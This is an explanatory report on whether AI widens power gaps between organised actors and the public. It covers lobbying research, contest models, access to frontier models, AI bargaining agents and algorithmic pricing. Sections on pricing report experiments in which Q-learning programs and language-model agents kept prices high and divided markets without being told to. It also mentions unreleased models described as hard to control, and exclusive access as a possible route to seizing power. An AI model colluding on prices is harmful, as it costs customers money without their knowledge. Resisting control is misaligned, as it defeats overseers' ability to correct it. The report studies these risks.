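# Power asymmetries between AI-equipped actors and the public, and whether they threaten democratic control

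## Power, democratic control and the gap between organised actors and the public

A power asymmetry is a lasting difference in how far two sides can get their way. Companies, governments and wealthy individuals have long had the advantage because, unlike most citizens, they can keep lawyers on call, commission polls, pay lobbyists and pursue thousands of claims at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of that work, and whoever can direct better AI, or more of it, can get more of the work done. Some researchers fear that this advantage could become too large for elections and laws to keep powerful actors in check.

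Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates and technologists for *AI and Democracy*, a report for the Packard Foundation, a US philanthropy. They concluded that AI is speeding up change in political and economic systems that were already under strain. They spoke to no venture capitalists and to few people aligned with the current US administration, so the report describes the views of one community, and it contains no measurements. Still, their conclusion is a good reason to look at who had the advantage before AI arrived.

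### The main terms

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who treated power as the probability that one party will carry out its will against resistance. A landlord who raises the rent and collects it despite the tenants' objections has power over them in this sense. The landlord might use threats, bargaining or persuasion, and might be acting lawfully.

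Democratic control is the public's ability to learn what the powerful are doing, to influence their decisions, and to remove or restrain them. Residents have some of it if they can read the town council's papers on a new rent rule, speak at the hearing and vote out the councillors who ignored them. Democratic control is easier to check than "democracy", which often covers much more. Shevin and colleagues' interviewees included economic dignity in democracy. In *AI and Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, George and Klaus (2026) describe competing conceptions built around citizen deliberation, representative institutions or social conditions. If nobody can remove a ruler when he stops following public opinion, the public lacks democratic control even during the years he follows it.

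An AI-equipped actor is a company, government, group or individual that can direct more capable AI, or much more of it, than most people can. An example would be a landlord with 10,000 flats whose AI systems read every lease, answer every complaint and prepare every court filing. A tenant who asks a free chatbot about her deposit would not qualify, because most people can do the same.

The capability gap between two actors is the difference in what they can get done, counting both the quality and the quantity of the AI each can use. A landlord and a tenant may use the same model, but a gap remains if the landlord can run it on 10,000 cases overnight while the tenant works through one. Stead and Hobbs worry mainly about extreme power concentration, where a few actors irreversibly disempower most people. They separate unequal access to models from unequal access to the chips and data centres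 behind them. They also point out that, even with equal access, an actor can gain an advantage by combining AI with something other people lack, as a government can with its police.

A population's baseline capacity is the knowledge, education and reasoning skill it brings to a contest, plus its access to AI. Tenants who know that their city limits rent increases start from a higher baseline than tenants who don't, whether or not any of them has a chatbot. Access to AI is counted separately from the rest because people can have one without the other, and because it is unclear how far knowledge protects people from influence.

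### Why small groups organise more easily

In a democracy, a large group such as tenants ought to have more influence than a small one such as landlords, but often it doesn't. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in his 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*. His later dictionary entry, *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), uses the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. The tariff raises the price every farmer receives, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and lets others pay, which economists call free riding. If most farmers reason this way, the campaign never gets going, although all of them would be better off with it.

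The more people share the benefits of lobbying, the less reason each has to pay for it. If two identical firms lobby for a subsidy, each receives half of what the lobbying brings in, so either may find it worth paying for alone. Each can also see what the other is doing, and they can bargain over who pays. With ten firms, each keeps a tenth of the benefit, and with a million beneficiaries, each keeps a millionth. Suppose a proposed rule would move $10 million a year from a million customers to two firms. Each firm stands to gain $5 million a year and can sensibly spend a good part of that on lawyers. Each customer stands to lose $10 a year, which is less than the value of the afternoon they would spend reading the draft rule.

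Olson found that differences in size among a group's members matter. The member with the most to gain may pay for some of the lobbying itself, and the smaller members then benefit for free. He called this the exploitation of the great by the small. It also means that an industry with one very large firm will probably have a lobby.

Large groups do organise, and Olson observed that those that last usually use "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Many unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deducted dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurers paid to farmers, and professional associations gave members referrals, publications and insurance. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no jobs that could be made conditional on membership. Olson also knew of no major country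 where most consumers belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers. He concluded that collective action tends overall, though not in every case, to favour people who are already well placed.

This claim is too strong if treated as a law without exceptions. Women and African Americans are very large groups, and both built movements that changed American law. A movement can start with a committed minority, and a bigger group is more likely to contain one. Technology also affects how easily groups can organise. Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that country people, "dispersed in distant places", could not combine as easily as townspeople. Olson attributed this partly to the poor transport and communications of the day, and thought the handicap had since become far smaller in developed countries. Cheaper communication makes it easier to take part, but people are still tempted to leave the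 work to others.

### Whose preferences US policy follows

If Olson was right, policy should favour organised and affluent groups. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014, using Gilens's data on 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change happened within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and organised interests shape policy, while average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this line of research.

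One reply is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6% of them. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a split that chance could easily produce. In 58 of the 98 cases where the rich got their way, they opposed a proposal that failed.

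The rich were more successful at getting new policy adopted. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle class opposed, against 26% of those that the middle class favoured and the rich opposed. The poor fared worse than either group, mainly because the other two blocked much of what they wanted. Branham and colleagues describe the rich's overall advantage as real but small, and add that small differences can accumulate over the years.

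Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found in 2015 that policy ends up roughly where it would if lawmakers followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting what you want is different from having influence, and that ordinary citizens often win because richer people happen to agree with them. The distinction matters because a public that wins only by coincidence will lose when richer people stop agreeing with it. Critics also suspected that the 2014 estimates were unstable because the opinions of the middle class and the rich are so closely matched (the correlation is 0.94). Gilens, in *Simulating representation*, re-estimated the uncertainty with 2,000 random draws from the data and got almost exactly the original margins of error.

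In a 2026 article, Enns criticises the method itself. Because the opinions of different income groups overlap, Gilens had run a separate analysis of only those proposals on which support among two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this filter can mislead through an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass. After the filter, those proposals tend to have high support among the affluent and low support among the poor. A single line through all the points is then too steep for the affluent and flat for the poor, even though support among the poor does go with a higher chance of passage once the proposals the affluent liked more are separated from those the poor liked more.

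Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups and applied Gilens's method to it. The method gave a responsiveness of 0.49 to the affluent and −0.01 to the poor, close to the 0.46 and 0.02 that Gilens got from real policies. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, the estimates became 0.31 for the affluent and 0.33 for the poor.

That does not establish equal influence, as Enns acknowledges. In further simulations where policy followed only one income group, the corrected method still found responsiveness to both, because the groups' opinions move so closely together. He therefore compared the public as a whole with organised interests, whose positions differ more. Both mattered, with coefficients on a common scale of 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between public opinion and business groups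 was not statistically significant.

None of this covers the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, an exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) argued that most people had always taken "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative claim, and that this claim still holds after the correction. Enns agreed that influence differs between the 90th percentile and the top, but not that a study of the 90th percentile can measure that difference.

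The safest conclusion is that organised business had real influence over US policy before AI, and that the general public probably had some too. These data stop in 2002 and do not show how much influence the super-rich had. The public's influence matters most for the argument about AI, because the public can lose influence only if it has some.

### A simple model of unequal contests

Weber treated power as a probability, and economists have formulas that do the same. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the ones that researchers use for lobbying, lawsuits, advertising and political campaigns. In each, a side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's. One of the simplest versions is:

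chance of prevailing = ax / (ax + by)

Here x and y are the efforts of the organised side and the public, in hours or money, and a and b are their productivity, or how much each side gets from a unit of effort. AI affects the outcome by changing a and b. With equal efforts (x = y), the organised side's chances are as follows.

| Situation | a | b | Chance of prevailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an advantage | 1 | 1 | 50% |
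| AI raises the organised side's productivity | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The public catches up part of the way | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Both sides gain equally | 4 | 4 | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative. The 4 keeps the arithmetic simple and is not based on any measurement of how much AI helps a lobbyist or a landlord.

Even so, only the ratio of ax to by matters in the formula, so giving both sides the same AI makes the contest even only if their efforts were already equal. Suppose the landlord puts in ten times as much effort as all the tenants combined. If both sides are equally productive, the landlord's chance of winning is 91%, and it stays at 91% if both then receive the same AI.

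The outcome also depends heavily on how decisive effort is. Jia and colleagues describe this with a parameter. When it is near zero, the contest is a lottery, and as it grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins. If ax and by are each raised to this power, a fourfold advantage in productivity gives a 67% chance of winning at equal effort when the power is one half, and 94% when it is two. The same AI could therefore matter much more in a contest decided by small differences than in a noisy one.

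The model leaves out free riding. It takes the public's effort y as given, but Olson argued that a large group will supply too little of it. The model also leaves out rules that cap influence. A spending limit holds down x but doesn't stop a from rising, whereas gains in productivity can't raise the cap set by one vote per person. Many contests also have more than two sides. Jia and colleagues extend the formula by adding a term for each contestant. If two companies with a productivity of 4 face a public with a productivity of 1, and all make equal efforts, the public's chance is 11%. But the companies may want opposite things, and the public may be content for one of them to win.

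Actors exert influence through market prices and contracts, public opinion, lobbying and the drafting of laws, election campaigns, and the state's power to monitor people and enforce its decisions.

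## Who has access to the strongest models and the means to run them

An AI-equipped actor can gain an advantage over the public from a better model, more computing power to run it, or the staff and data to use it well. Reducing one of these advantages doesn't always reduce the others. Lower prices, for example, let a tenant buy more AI, but they don't give her access to a stronger model that her landlord can use and nobody will sell her.

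### Models that most people cannot use

By late 2026 the strongest models were not on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable at a given time) for internal use or to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

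The sources were anonymous and gave no scores, so the size of this lead is unknown. Some public evidence supports it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. But an unreleased model isn't always far ahead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) covered a model that Anthropic staff were using heavily in August for coding and generating data. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than it had seen earlier in the year. It also said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

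Companies also release models to selected users. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Its Project Glasswing programme gave organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase access to the model so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. A bank's customers probably benefit even though they can't use the model. But Anthropic decided, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves first. Some researchers see this kind of exclusive access as a possible route to seizing power.

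Two-tier releases have since become common. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reported that in November the company put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans and kept the less guarded Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but reserve the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first.

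The public version, Fable 5, seems to lose little on most tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers handled its safety filters, which could block a request or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this substitution on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. But outsiders could not independently test Mythos 5, so the public can't check how much more its selected users get.

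Selected users have made research advances with early access to models. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that PSI's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by its third day. Ordinary customers, meanwhile, can lose the access they have. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, and AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to US export controls.

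### Computing power

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. For 2026 alone, the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, based on the figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026).

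An individual might pay $20 a month, the price OpenAI set when it opened its personal agents to subscribers in December. The four companies' budget would pay for about three billion such subscriptions for a year. But that comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the new hardware will serve subscribers. Comparing how much AI each side can buy would be fairer.

AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of a word. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, a tenancy dispute that requires the model to read 50,000 tokens (about a hundred pages) and write 5,000 would cost 60 cents, and a landlord could process 10,000 such disputes for $6,000. The tenant can afford 60 cents too, so the price of computing may hardly matter in a single dispute. It matters when one side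 wants to pursue every case at once, or to make hundreds of attempts at the same case and keep the best. Anthropic also runs Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast for double the price, which could be useful close to a filing deadline.

Being able to pay for computing power matters less if the supply runs out. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, included an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, companies that own data centres can serve themselves first. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, and that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most other governments and their citizens will therefore depend heavily on computing power abroad.

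### Staff and data

Even the best models still need competent people to choose their tasks, catch their mistakes and finish the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A large landlord has lawyers and analysts to supervise a model, whereas a tenant has to judge for herself whether a chatbot has misread the housing code. If models become reliable enough to work without supervision, this part of the landlord's advantage should shrink.

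The advantage in data may last longer. The landlord knows what thousands of tenants agreed to pay, which complaints they dropped and which cases they won. His staff can give those records to a model or use them for post-training (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular aim). The tenant has only her own lease and whatever is public. Even with a better chatbot, she can't find out what her neighbours settled for if nobody has published it.

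### The gap in months

Of the three advantages, the quality of models is the easiest to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale of general ability. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead in points converts into time as follows:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points / 14

At the average rate of progress, a 5-point lead takes about four months to close, but a rival with a model nearly ready can close it much faster. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

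The lag of open-weight models matters more to the public. Anyone can download, run and alter these models' trained parameters, and no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In Epoch's data, the open-weight Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, when Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. The difference of about 5 points converts to a lag of 4.4 months. The first closed model to pass Kimi K3's score had come out 133 days earlier, which is also about 4.4 months.

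The two methods don't always give the same result. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The same number of points represents less time when progress is faster, and the best score was rising unusually fast at the time, by almost 9 points between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026, or about 20 points a year.

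The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a margin of error about as large as the model's lag when both are measured in months. Epoch also revises its scores. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the data for the May comparison and 161.7 by September, a difference equivalent to two months.

The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses a different index and measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. At the ECI's usual pace, those lags would correspond to 3.6 and 6.8 points. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

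Open models lag further behind closed models in some skills than in others. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills and found a smaller lag than in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for hacking and for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

| Ability | Source | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
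| General | Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking | Import AI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |

Standard tests may overstate the abilities of open models. When Moonshot launched its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above every other model compared in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) except Claude Opus 5.5. But in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, it came first among open models and only 13th overall, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

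All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far behind people are when they rely on open models, but it probably understates the gap between the public and the companies' own researchers. It also can't be converted into the productivity figures in the contest formula, because nobody has shown how much a few months of progress adds to the chance of winning a lawsuit or blocking a law.

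### Whether a lead can grow by itself

A lead of a few months is more serious if it tends to grow. AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and produce training data. If a company's best model makes its researchers faster, they will build the next model sooner, and that model will speed them up again. Rivals without an equally good model would fall further behind.

Parts of this loop already exist. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that an OpenAI model had helped to train itself and that Anthropic's Cowork tool had built itself. In November, Linford reported that evaluators thought Anthropic's pace had doubled, but more chips or better training methods could also explain a faster pace. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above Epoch's trend line, which put it five months ahead of the trend, but its score was still around the top edge of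 the range that Epoch's method would predict.

A faster pace also doesn't guarantee a growing lead. Suppose a company is 5 points ahead and doubles its pace to 28 points a year while its rivals continue at 14. A year later it is 19 points ahead, and the rivals would need 16 months to reach the level it has then. If the rivals double their pace too, the lead stays at 5 points, which they would need only two months to cover. The outcome depends on whether rivals get research tools of similar quality. A company can prevent that for a while by keeping its best model to itself, but it also has to divide scarce chips between research and paying customers.

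Competition has so far kept the leaders close together and pushed prices down. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found three open-weight models about as capable as leading closed ones, at between one-sixth and half the price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the landlord's 10,000 cases would cost $1,500 instead of $6,000, while the tenant would save 45 cents on a single case. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. It warned that cheap, capable open models could be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins, which help pay for the next generation of models.

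Few people can run the best open models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is too much for a single consumer machine. Most users have to rent access to it from a company with a data centre, though they can at least choose among several. Smaller models also catch up. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance from a year or less earlier.

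Rivals can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, in which they send it many questions and train another model on its answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering the same methods independently. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors.

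The importance of distillation is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, so rivals can't use it to copy a model that is only available inside the company that built it. If Anthropic and OpenAI start keeping their best models for internal use, they will weaken one of the main things that have kept the gap small.

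### Who controls the companies

A few companies therefore decide who gets the strongest models and when. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives unusual detail about who controls one of them, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, because a company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

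In most companies, people who sell or give away their shares lose the votes attached to them. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without weakening their control. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended, so its strength depends on the limits on those amendments.

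There is a case for this structure. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and investors who want a dangerous model released quickly will have little leverage over founders they can't outvote. A board chosen by the trust could also stand up to the founders. But the structure offers little protection if the founders and trustees are both wrong, and the public elects neither group. Going public will require Anthropic to disclose more about its business, which helps people learn what it is doing. Buying its shares, however, won't give them a realistic way to change its decisions or remove the people making them.

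Governments have more leverage, as customers and as regulators. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic's leaders could refuse, but they could not stop the government from getting a comparable model elsewhere. Critics said the OpenAI agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

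## Bargaining and pricing in markets

A better AI model gives an actor power over other people only if it changes what happens to them. Prices are a good place to look for such changes because they are easy to measure. A company can use AI to bargain better, to set prices that its rivals then match, or to influence what each customer sees and pays.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as buying and negotiating on someone's behalf) bargained over real goods. Most economic studies of such bargaining use imaginary ones. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging platform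 and closed deals without human approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey.

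All four markets offered the same goods, so Anthropic could compare an item's price when different models bought and sold it. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Across all 782 deals, the average effects on price were smaller but still large relative to the prices.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Price difference | As a share of the median price ($12.00) | As a share of the mean price ($20.05) |
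|---|---|---|---|
| As seller | $2.68 more | 22% | 13% |
| As buyer | $2.45 less | 20% | 12% |

The estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's p-values (0.030 and 0.015) imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Their items were 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

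People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

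Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect either. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining difference of about $1 was not significant. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

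The participants were a small, self-selected group of employees at the company that made both models. They traded household goods with colleagues, and at least one asked his agent to be nice rather than haggle. Opus may also have been better at spotting promising deals, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at bargaining. A landlord and a tenant have more at stake and less goodwill, so a difference in skill between their agents could matter more or less than it did here.

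Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same pattern in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and property, with each model playing both buyer and seller. They used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, as a benchmark. Weaker models paid roughly 2% more when buying from it than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, or about $600 on a $30,000 car, and earned 9.5% less on average when selling to it.

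The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was always the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was always the seller. If that holds in real markets, a shopper will gain less from upgrading her agent than she loses when the shop upgrades its own.

These models are old, and GPT-3.5 came out more than two years before DeepSeek-R1, whereas the gap between open and closed models today is three to seven months. But Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and the larger versions got better deals in both roles. Differences in size will probably persist across model generations, because a small model that runs on a phone will always be cheaper than a large one in a data centre.

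Better models may not solve the problem, since *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) links exploitative patterns in bargaining to biases that remain common in frontier models. Evenly matched agents can also lose value by taking too long to agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents in simulated supply-chain negotiations reached agreement 98.9% of the time but needed about three rounds, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After accounting for the cost of delay, the agents kept 66% of the available value, compared with 96% for the rational bargainers.

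Competition helps the weaker side more reliably than clever bargaining does. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers did worse against a monopolist whichever model they used. A tenant who can choose among several landlords has less need of a good negotiator, and a shop's agent can't exploit a weaker negotiator if the shop charges everyone the listed price. Publishing what other people paid would also help, because a bad deal is hard to recognise without a comparison. The law offers little help so far, and Anthropic's researchers write that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't yet exist.

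### How pricing software can keep prices high

Sellers can charge buyers more without out-bargaining them if all the sellers keep their prices high. When they agree to do so, they form a cartel, which is illegal. Economists worry that pricing software could keep prices high without an agreement.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,500 for one day, after which its rival cuts its price too and both are stuck at $600. Let d be the value a station puts on a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar today. The two options are then worth:

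keep the high price = 1,000 / (1 − d)

undercut = 1,500 + 600d / (1 − d)

Keeping the high price pays whenever d is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Most businesses value tomorrow's profit far more than that, so the threat of a price war can keep both prices high even if the owners never speak to each other.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products in a simulated market, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how profitable every possible price would be in every situation, where the situation is what both sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

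new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *a* sets how fast the program learns. The formula contains no term for the rival's interests and no instruction to cooperate, but the programs still ended up charging more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), the other cut too, and prices then slowly rose again. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as the petrol stations do.

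That explanation is now in doubt. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and again got high prices. They then switched off the learning and paired programs that had trained in separate runs. Coordination fell by 80%, so each program seemed to have learned a routine specific to its training partner. They concluded that the punishment would not have deterred a well-chosen price cut, and that prices stayed high because the programs never tried one.

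A regulator who looks for retaliation could miss high prices that arise without it, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also warns, even though these prices cost customers just as much.

It is less clear how far the results of these simulations apply to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The method is also slow. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the programs in the 2020 experiment needed a million steps to settle. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, so a million steps would take about 114 years. However, the same paper shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in some runs.

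Language models don't have to learn pricing from scratch. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues, who claim to be the first to test whether such models collude on price without being told to. Their agents reached prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating.

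Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. The petrol station example shows why. A patient station (d = 0.9) values keeping the high price at $10,000 and undercutting at $6,900, but a less patient one (d = 0.5) values them at $2,000 and $2,100, so it undercuts. Competition may therefore survive better where sellers use different models with different aims than where they all use the same one.

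The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the main finding of a 2024 study, *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, was that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had merely helped owners judge demand, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but owners chose whether to adopt it, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

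Every seller with the software gains in such a market, and those without it may gain too, because they can raise their prices when their rivals do. Drivers can't tell from the posted price what they would have paid under competition. They also have little legal protection. Under US law collusion requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a proposal for regulators to audit the data that pricing programs collect and check whether the programs' behaviour is plausibly non-collusive. Without a measure like this, drivers' main protection is that a seller may find it profitable to undercut the others.

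### The RealPage rent case

The law can do more when sellers share information. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the company aligned competing landlords' rents by feeding their private data into its software. For example, if two landlords report their current leases, each can get a recommendation that reflects the other's rents without the two having to communicate.

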